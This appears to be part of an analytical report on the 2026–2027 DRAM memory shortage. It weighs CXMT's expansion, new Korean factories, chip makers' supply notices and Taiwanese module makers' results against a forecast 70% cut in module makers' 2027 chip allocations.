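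CXMT will account for a smaller share of the extra memory than of the extra wafer capacity. Wang and colleagues expect it to have about 17% of the world's wafer capacity at the end of 2027, but to ship only 12% of the bits. This is partly because new capacity takes time to produce chips, and partly because CXMT has an older process and a lower yield (the proportion of chips that work). Wang and colleagues suspect that its yield is below the 85–90% normal for a mature process of this kind, and they put its cost per bit of DDR5 more than 30% above that of the big three.

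CXMT's DDR5 is good enough for ordinary PCs. Chang called it competitive, and the American company Corsair has sold CXMT chips in a module rated at 6,000 million transfers a second, a common speed for gaming PCs.

CXMT will use some of its new capacity for HBM, as the big three do. American export controls have barred the sale of advanced HBM to China since December 2024, and Wang and colleagues expect the Chinese government to press CXMT to fill the gap. They estimate that CXMT will use 55,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2027, up from 30,000 a year earlier. The increase would take 25,000 of the 70,000 wafers a month that CXMT adds in 2027. Those wafers would produce little usable memory, because the estimated yield for CXMT's eight-layer HBM3 is about 25%.

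CXMT has plenty of money to expand. Its July 2026 listing in Shanghai raised 57.9 billion yuan (about $8.5 billion), according to TechNews' *中國記憶體擴產推進，業者看有效產能釋出仍需時間* (2026). The company had sought 29.5 billion yuan. Its shares rose more than 500% on their first day, July 27, and it was China's most valuable company by the end of the week, according to *CXMT's blockbuster IPO will test whether China's memory makers are ready* (2026), an article republished by the office of US Senator Banks.

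However, more investment cannot add much output in 2027. *China's CXMT Eyes Second Beijing Fab To Fight Memory Shortage* (Leong, 2026) reports that CXMT was still in early talks in August about funding a second Beijing factory. *China's CXMT targets 30% DRAM memory market share by 2030* (Shilov, 2026) describes plans for a sixth very large factory, but adds that limited access to advanced chipmaking tools is holding the company back. People in the industry told TechNews that the effect on supply would depend on construction, yield and demand.

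Wang and colleagues count all of this capacity and still expect the shortage to worsen. They expect supply to fall short of demand by a high single-digit percentage in 2026 and by a low to mid-teens percentage in 2027. CXMT also expected supply to stay tight through the second half of 2026 (Li, 2026, *CXMT sees tight DRAM supply through 2H26*), although it profits from high prices as much as its rivals do.

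### Who gets CXMT's chips

CXMT earns most of its revenue from LPDDR, a type of memory that module makers seldom use. TrendForce reports that LPDDR brought in 66% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 and DDR 32%. CXMT's LPDDR goes mainly to Chinese device makers, including Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo, Transsion and Lenovo, according to *China's CXMT Gains Global Foothold with Huawei and Xiaomi* (Song, 2026).

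Much of the DDR also has buyers already. Song reports that the Chinese internet company Tencent signed a supply contract in June worth more than 20 billion yuan over three to five years, apparently for server memory. Alibaba's cloud business is another major customer, and Alibaba owns nearly 4% of CXMT. As CXMT moves further into server memory, foreign module makers could lose out to cloud providers for its supply as well.

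Two figures for CXMT's sales outside mainland China differ widely. Yicai's *CXMT's USD4.3 Billion IPO Could Be Star Market's Second-Largest* (2026) cites the prospectus as showing that overseas sales, excluding Hong Kong, made up only 3% of revenue in 2025. Song reports that CXMT booked 63.8% of its revenue outside the mainland in the first half of 2026. The second figure includes chips that leave China inside Chinese phones, as well as sales in Hong Kong, where many customers settle their purchases because it is convenient for foreign currency. CXMT did not publish a separate figure for Hong Kong in 2026, so the 63.8% is weak evidence of how many loose chips a module maker in Taiwan or the United States can buy.

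American policy discourages some foreign companies from buying CXMT's chips. The Pentagon keeps a list of companies that it links to China's military. In February 2026 it published a version without CXMT but quickly withdrew it, S&P Global reported, and CXMT was still on the list in September, according to TechSpot. A 2022 US law also provides for a ban on CXMT's chips in federal purchases. Neither measure bars Taiwanese module makers from buying the chips, but industrial customers that do business with the US government may not accept them.

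The PC makers HP, Asus and Acer have put small amounts of CXMT memory in a limited number of notebooks for sale outside the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *Three major PC makers now using Chinese memory*, which cites Nikkei Asia. In July 2026, TrendForce's *PC Brands Expand Chinese Memory Adoption Amid Rising Costs* cited a report that Asus, MSI, Gigabyte and Acer were speeding up their certification or adoption of Chinese memory and storage.

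Phone makers are interested too. TechNode's *Samsung MX reportedly considers Chinese DRAM for low-end phones in China* (2026) relays a Korean report that Samsung's phone division was considering Chinese LPDDR5X for cheaper models sold in China. The report did not name a supplier or say whether Samsung had decided. Samsung has only 0.6% of the Chinese phone market, so the quantities would be small. Still, it would be remarkable for the largest DRAM manufacturer's phone division to buy memory from a Chinese rival.

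These buyers may not save much. Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT's average price in the first quarter was only 5–10% below that of the big three, and some of that gap came from selling less server memory. A merchant in Shenzhen told Yicai that CXMT's products cost as much as Samsung's or more. Farooqui (2026) reports in *Apple's China memory gamble backfires* that when Apple approached CXMT, the company asked for higher prices than Samsung did, and Chinese companies had already reserved its capacity. Song says CXMT also refused Huawei's request for a price cut. This is strong evidence against Chen's expectation of cheap Chinese memory, at least while the shortage lasts.

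Module makers get some CXMT chips. The Chinese brands Gloway and KingBank use them, according to Liu's *Chinese memory vendors snub industry giants in favor of homegrown RAM chips*. Corsair, a seller outside China, uses them too, according to The Next Web's *Corsair is now using Chinese DRAM in its DDR5 kits*. The evidence for Corsair's use is screenshots of one 16-gigabyte module, which do not show how many such modules it has sold.

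CXMT could also help module makers indirectly. If Lenovo or Acer buys more from CXMT, it needs less from Samsung, which can then sell the difference to someone else. But module makers would probably have to wait behind cloud providers for those chips, as they did when Chinese providers cut their orders.

### Apacer's plan and the Taiwanese chip makers

Apacer was looking for other suppliers before Chang gave his warning. Han reported that in June it had just obtained a new batch of DDR4 and was testing DDR5 from Nanya, one of its two long-term suppliers. It was also open to buying DDR4 from Winbond.

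Nanya and Winbond are small. Financial News (2026) puts the big three's share of the DRAM market at 87% in the second quarter of 2026 and CXMT's at 10%, which leaves 3% for all other manufacturers combined. Song cites a lower figure for CXMT, 7%, from the research firm Counterpoint. CXMT's own accounts support the higher figure, since they imply revenue of nearly $15 billion that quarter, or 9–10% of the $154.7 billion total.

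If the other manufacturers also supply about 3% of the world's bits, a 20% increase in their output would add 0.6% to world supply. Module makers as a group normally take 9–14% of all bits, so the increase would replace only 4–7% of their usual supply even if they got all of it. Apacer needs only about 0.1% of the world's bits, so Nanya and Winbond could replace much of what it loses from Samsung if they chose to, but they could not do the same for Kingston or the whole group.

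### When the big three's new factories will help

In July 2026 财联社 reported start dates for new factories in South Korea. Samsung and SK Hynix had brought forward all of these dates except possibly the one for the first part of P5.

| Factory | Company | Planned start of production |
|---|---|---|
| Yongin Y1 | SK Hynix | February 2027 |
| Pyeongtaek P5, first part | Samsung | July 2027 |
| Yongin Y2 | SK Hynix | Second half of 2028 |
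| Pyeongtaek P5, second part | Samsung | 2029 |
| New Yongin site | Samsung | 2029 |

Wang and colleagues expect Micron to add more capacity in 2027 than either Korean company.

A factory needs time after it opens before it can ship chips in volume. The company installs machines in stages and adjusts each production step until enough of the chips work. Large customers then test the chips before placing big orders. Each wafer takes months to process, and packaging and testing add more time.

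Suppose, for example, that SK Hynix's extra 60,000 wafers a month in 2027 all come from Yongin Y1, and that the factory reaches this rate gradually between the start of March and the end of December. If chips reach customers four months after their wafers enter production, customers would receive chips from about 108,000 of these wafers in 2027, or 15% of what the factory could process in a full year at its final rate. If Samsung's P5 starts in July and reaches 50,000 wafers a month by December, customers would receive chips from about 17,000 of its wafers in 2027, or 3% of a full year's production at that rate. Together the two factories would add about 0.5% to the world's DRAM wafers in 2027.

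Capacity that opened during 2026 will help more, because it can run for the whole of 2027. Based on estimates by Wang and colleagues, the big three will average about 9% more wafers in 2027 than in 2026. But if HBM's share of wafers rises as TrendForce forecasts, HBM will use almost all of that increase, leaving the big three with about as many wafers for conventional DRAM as before. This calculation combines two firms' estimates, so it is only approximate.

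It suggests that the big three can increase their conventional DRAM supply mainly by getting more bits from each wafer. If that gain is 7%, as 财联社's figures imply, their conventional supply grows by 7% instead of the 15% forecast for the whole industry. Module makers would then lose 70% of their supply from the big three if other customers bought 16–21% more from those companies, rather than the 24–30% calculated earlier. CXMT's growth eases the overall shortage but also means that less of the industry's growth comes from the companies Chang was talking about.

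### How much could reach module makers in 2027

CXMT is the only alternative supplier large enough to help module makers as a group. If it ships 12% of the world's DRAM bits in 2027, and DDR makes up between a third and 60% of its shipments, its DDR output would equal about 5–9% of the world's 2026 supply. The 60% upper limit comes from a source who told Yicai that LPDDR was more than 40% of CXMT's shipments.

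If 3% of this DDR went to module makers outside China, in line with CXMT's overseas sales in 2025, it would cover 1–3% of what all module makers normally use. A quarter of it would cover roughly 8–25%, but that would be a very large change. Some of these chips already reach module makers outside China, so the increase over 2026 would be smaller than these figures. Chinese module makers such as Ramaxel and Kimtigo are in a better position because they can buy from CXMT without the same political difficulties.

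The new Korean factories will add almost no supply for module makers before the last months of 2027, and cloud providers are likely to get most of the factories' first chips. New sources could therefore soften a moderate cut in 2027, but could not make up for a 70% cut across all module makers. A small company such as Apacer has a better chance of replacing the supply it loses, if its customers can use chips from Nanya or Winbond.

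## Whether module makers' supply has fallen since July 2026

Forecasters differ on module makers' supply in 2027 because they disagree about how much DRAM the chip makers have committed to other buyers, how much new supply module makers can get, and whether data-center operators will take everything they have ordered.

Estimates of how much memory capacity is already committed range from about half to nearly all. In September, DIGITIMES's *記憶體LTA綁住50~70%產能 上游原廠仍「做莊」拉長產業榮景* (2026) put long-term agreements at 50–70% of capacity, with terms of three to five years. SK Hynix said in October that its agreements covered more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, as Herbst reports in *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* (2026). The big three could still have sold out by August, because a chip maker can allocate a year's output without signing a long contract. Their 2027 allocations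 include small and medium-sized buyers, according to 凤凰网's *2027年DRAM大缺货！存储原厂突发“友善通知* (2026), so some of the "sold out" capacity may be going to module makers.

Chip makers also have a reason to keep some supply outside long-term agreements. 蘇 (2026), in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*, reports that TrendForce found some of these agreements keep server memory prices within a set range, so those prices have risen less than the market average. A module maker without an agreement may pay more for the same chip than a cloud provider does.

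Acer's chief executive thinks new supply has already caught up with demand for most products. Module makers expect little relief before 2028, because CXMT has other customers and the new Korean factories will open too late to help much in 2027.

Data-center orders matter more than either of these because they are so large. By TrendForce's estimates, server memory other than HBM makes up about 42% of DRAM bits. If data centers took 10% less of it, chip makers would have about 4% of world supply to sell elsewhere, equal to 30–47% of what module makers normally buy. But when Chinese cloud providers cut their planned orders in the fourth quarter, North American providers took most or all of the freed memory.

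### The notices of September 2026

In mid-September Gerry Chen, Team Group's general manager, said that module makers had recently received supply notices from the chip makers, according to Han. 凤凰网 calls them 友善通知, or "friendly notices", and reports that the chip makers warned in them that they would ship much less in 2027, that the DRAM shortage was very large, and that customers had booked almost all of their capacity for 2027 and 2028.

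Gerry Chen expected the shortage to be worst in the first half of 2027, when Team Group would find very few chips to buy. The company's plan for the year was to hold a safety stock and choose which customers to supply. DRAM makes up 75–80% of its business.

These notices are the most direct support for Chang's warning because they came from the suppliers and concern the same year. Neither account gives a percentage, so the notices do not confirm his number. Chip makers also benefit from sending such notices, because a customer who expects a shortage is more willing to accept a higher price or a long commitment.

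凤凰网 also expects phone and PC makers to get noticeably less DRAM in 2027 than in 2026. If so, module makers would share the reduction with much larger customers, and their own supply could fall by less than if suppliers filled all the larger customers' orders first.

### The October estimate of a 30–50% cut

In late October, unnamed industry sources told Han that DRAM supply from leading manufacturers would shrink by 30–50% for the next two to three quarters. Neither the summary of Han's article nor 金融界's *DRAM涨价踩刹车！Q4涨幅从80%骤降至20%* (2026), which relays the 50% figure, identifies the affected buyers.

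The estimate is very unlikely to refer to total supply. The big three take 87% of DRAM revenue. If they make a similar share of the bits, cutting all their shipments by 30–50% would remove 26–44% of the world's DRAM. A cut that large would have made prices jump, but TrendForce expected conventional DRAM contract prices to rise by only 10–15% in the fourth quarter.

The chip makers' inventories are also evidence against that interpretation. A company that kept its factories running but shipped 30–50% less would add four to six and a half weeks of output to its inventory every quarter. 金融界 reports that chip makers hold only two to four weeks of inventory.

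The sources were probably describing supply to module makers and other low-priority buyers, since Han reports regularly on Taiwan's module makers and the sources may well work for them. If so, the October estimate is lower than Chang's figure and directly comparable to it.

### Deliveries in late 2026

In early October, chip makers were still delivering the volumes they had agreed with PC makers and module makers for each quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce findings reported by 蘇.

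A month later, Gerry Chen described tighter supply on Team Group's November 2 earnings call. "We have contracts but can't get enough volume," he said, according to Tom's Hardware's *Team Group CEO warns memory crisis could reach point*. The company was buying the rest on the spot market, where he said prices were 30–50% above contract prices.

Both accounts can be true if the agreed volumes were smaller than Team Group wanted. Or chip makers may have begun to deliver less in October. But Gerry Chen was comparing supply with what Team Group needed, so his remark does not show that the company received fewer chips than before.

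Team Group is also expanding, with a new site in New Taipei City that will raise its production capacity by about 50% from the second quarter of 2027 (Han, 2026, *Team Group expands capacity 50% for AI and industrial control*). A module maker expecting to lose 70% of its chips for years would have little use for the space, but Team Group may have bought it for 2028 and later, since Gerry Chen expects supply and demand to balance in the second half of 2028 at the earliest.

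Adata's chairman said in early December that DRAM would be short throughout 2027, according to DIGITIMES's *威剛陳立白直言「講人話」 2027年DRAM全年缺貨、NAND估2Q回溫* (2026). That agrees with TrendForce's outlook for DRAM. The chairman expects the NAND market to pick up in the second quarter, while TrendForce expects NAND prices to keep falling that quarter. The headline forecast includes no figure for Adata's own allocation.

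### Module makers' results since July

The module makers' accounts provide a rough check on these statements. Adata's third-quarter revenue in the table is the ten-month total in Han (2026), *Adata revenue to dip slightly in 4Q26 as AI investment shifts overseas*, minus its first-half and October revenue. Adata's profit is from 三立新聞網's *25年來最猛獲利！威剛前三季賺336億 EPS首飆破百元大關*, and Team Group's results are from Herbst.

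| Company | Revenue | Profit | Inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apacer | September higher than August and than a year earlier | Second-quarter net profit NT$2.7 billion | NT$12.4 billion at the end of June |
| Adata | Third quarter about NT$53.0 billion; October NT$17.06 billion; November NT$15.69 billion | Third-quarter net profit NT$12.61 billion, about 24% of revenue | More than NT$30 billion of chips in late February |
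| Team Group | Third quarter NT$10.14 billion | Third-quarter net profit NT$3.62 billion; gross margin 49.3% | – |

Revenue is price times volume, so it can rise while volume falls. If prices triple and a company sells half as many modules, its revenue is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 times the original. Even a 70% fall in volume would leave revenue unchanged if prices rose to about 3.3 times their old level.

Adata's revenue in October 2026 was 282% higher than a year earlier, but the volume of memory it sold may have fallen, because DRAM prices rose even more. Herbst reports figures from Team Group's call that put the contract price of 16-gigabit DDR5 chips at $48 each in September 2026, against $8.70 eleven months earlier. The price was therefore 5.5 times as high, while Adata's revenue was 3.8 times as high. If all of Adata's selling prices had followed the DDR5 contract price, it would have sold about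 31% less memory than in October 2025. The real change was probably smaller, because Adata also sells NAND products and its selling prices do not exactly follow contract prices.

Team Group's accounts also don't show whether the company sold more or less memory. Its revenue rose by nearly 34% from the second quarter to the third. If its selling prices rose by 13–18%, in line with TrendForce's forecast for contract prices, the company sold 14–19% more memory. If they rose by 40%, the third-quarter increase reported by 金融界, it sold about 4% less.

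A company can also sell more or fewer chips than it receives. Module makers were building up stock for 2027 in the summer, so they may have received more chips than they sold. If deliveries fall in early 2027, they can draw on that stock to keep sales up for a while. The inventory figures for Apacer and Adata predate Chang's warning, so they cannot show whether the companies have begun drawing on their stock.

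Margins show how much a module maker is gaining from older, cheaper chips. Adata's net profit fell from about 33% of revenue in the first half to 24% in the third quarter, although the profit itself was a record. Taxes and other items affect net profit, but the fall is consistent with a Taiwanese broker's report, covered by 三立新聞網 on December 1, that module makers' cheap stock is running out. But Team Group's gross margin rose from 42.8% to 49.3%. Neither change shows how many chips the companies received, since a module maker with a full allocation at higher prices would also run out of cheap stock.

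Adata expected its fourth-quarter revenue to be lower than its third-quarter revenue because customers were buying less as they adjusted their inventories. Its revenue for October and November totaled NT$32.75 billion, so it would need NT$20.3 billion in December to match the third quarter. Chip supply was therefore not the only limit on Adata's sales, at least at the end of 2026.

### What DDR5 prices show

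A 32-gigabyte DDR5 kit, a common choice for a new desktop PC, cost about $675 on average in the United States in late November, and the price was still rising, according to *RAM Prices in 2027* (Pritchard, 2026). The August price of about $392 came from a single listing, so the two are not strictly comparable, but the 72% difference is far larger than the increases TrendForce forecast for contract prices over those months.

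The kit holds 16 chips of 16 gigabits each. At September's contract price of $48, the chips alone would cost $768, more than the finished kit. Gerry Chen's premium of 30–50% implies a spot price of roughly $62–72 per chip, or $1,000–1,150 for all 16. Shops were probably selling kits made with older chips, though most kit makers may also have paid less than $48 per chip.

If new chips cost this much, a module maker buying on the spot market would lose money on an ordinary PC kit and do better selling to companies that can pay more. Team Group earned 64.6% of its revenue from business customers from January to September 2026, up from 24.6% in the same months of 2025. Herbst reports that Gerry Chen attributed the shift to market demand rather than a deliberate change of strategy. Shops could therefore run short of kits even if module makers received as many chips as before.

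The kit's price isn't enough to work out the size of an allocation cut, because the price also depends on how strongly customers react to increases. If each 1% rise in price reduces purchases by about 0.5%, a 30% fall in supply could double the price. If each 1% rise reduces purchases by about 1.7%, doubling the price would take a 70% fall in supply. Demand can also shift at the same time, such as when PC buyers rush to buy before the next price increase.

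A stable price would be equally hard to interpret. Transcend's chairman expects memory prices to level off in the short term, according to DIGITIMES. That could happen because supply has improved or because consumers have stopped buying, and in the second case module makers' allocations might keep falling.

### Which figures point to a 70% cut

Chang's figure is the highest published. The notices and Gerry Chen's difficulty in getting chips support a steep fall, but neither includes a figure for 2027. The table converts the numerical estimates into a cut in module makers' full-year supply. Goldman Sachs' June forecast of the DRAM shortage and the share of customers' requests that was filled both come from 凤凰网.

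| Published figure | Implied cut in 2027 | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Chang's projection | 70% | None |
| Goldman Sachs: DRAM supply 5.9% below demand in 2027 | 42–66% | Module makers want as much as they received in 2026 and bear the whole shortage |
| Most customers received 60–70% of what they requested | 30–40% | Module makers fared like most customers and requested their 2026 volume |
| Supply down 30–50% for two to three quarters | 15–38% | The estimate refers to module makers, and the cut falls entirely in 2027 |

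The Goldman row describes an extreme case, because PC makers and cloud providers are also going without some memory. The share of requests is weaker evidence. 凤凰网 takes it from a collection of supply-chain reports and adds that none of the big three plans new production lines, although Samsung and SK Hynix are due to open factories in 2027.

Inflated requests could also make the cut look larger than it is. A module maker that requested 50% more than its 2026 volume and received 60–70% of its request would get 90–105% of its 2026 volume. Receiving 60–70% would amount to a 70% cut only if the module maker had requested just 43–50% of its 2026 volume, which makes little sense when chips are scarce. Module makers could still have received a much smaller share of their requests than most customers did.

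The October estimate could be consistent with Chang's figure only if supply got much worse after mid-2027. If deliveries ran at half their 2026 rate for the first two quarters, module makers would have received 25% of their 2026 total by the end of June. For them to finish the year at 30%, deliveries in the second half would have to fall to a tenth of the 2026 rate, when new factories should be starting to add supply.

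Chang's forecast is about deliveries in 2027, which has not begun. Results and prices from 2026 therefore cannot confirm or refute the forecast, and neither can TrendForce's finding that chip makers were delivering the agreed volumes.

Revenue should be a better guide to supply in 2027, because prices are unlikely to rise as fast as they did in 2026. TrendForce's forecasts imply that the average contract price will be about 45% higher in 2027 than in 2026. If module makers sold 70% less DRAM and their selling prices rose by the same percentage, their DRAM revenue would fall by 56%. If they sold 30% less, it would stay almost level. Module makers could delay the fall for several months by selling from stock, but Adata publishes its revenue every month, so the effect of a 70% cut lasting all year should appear well before the annual accounts.
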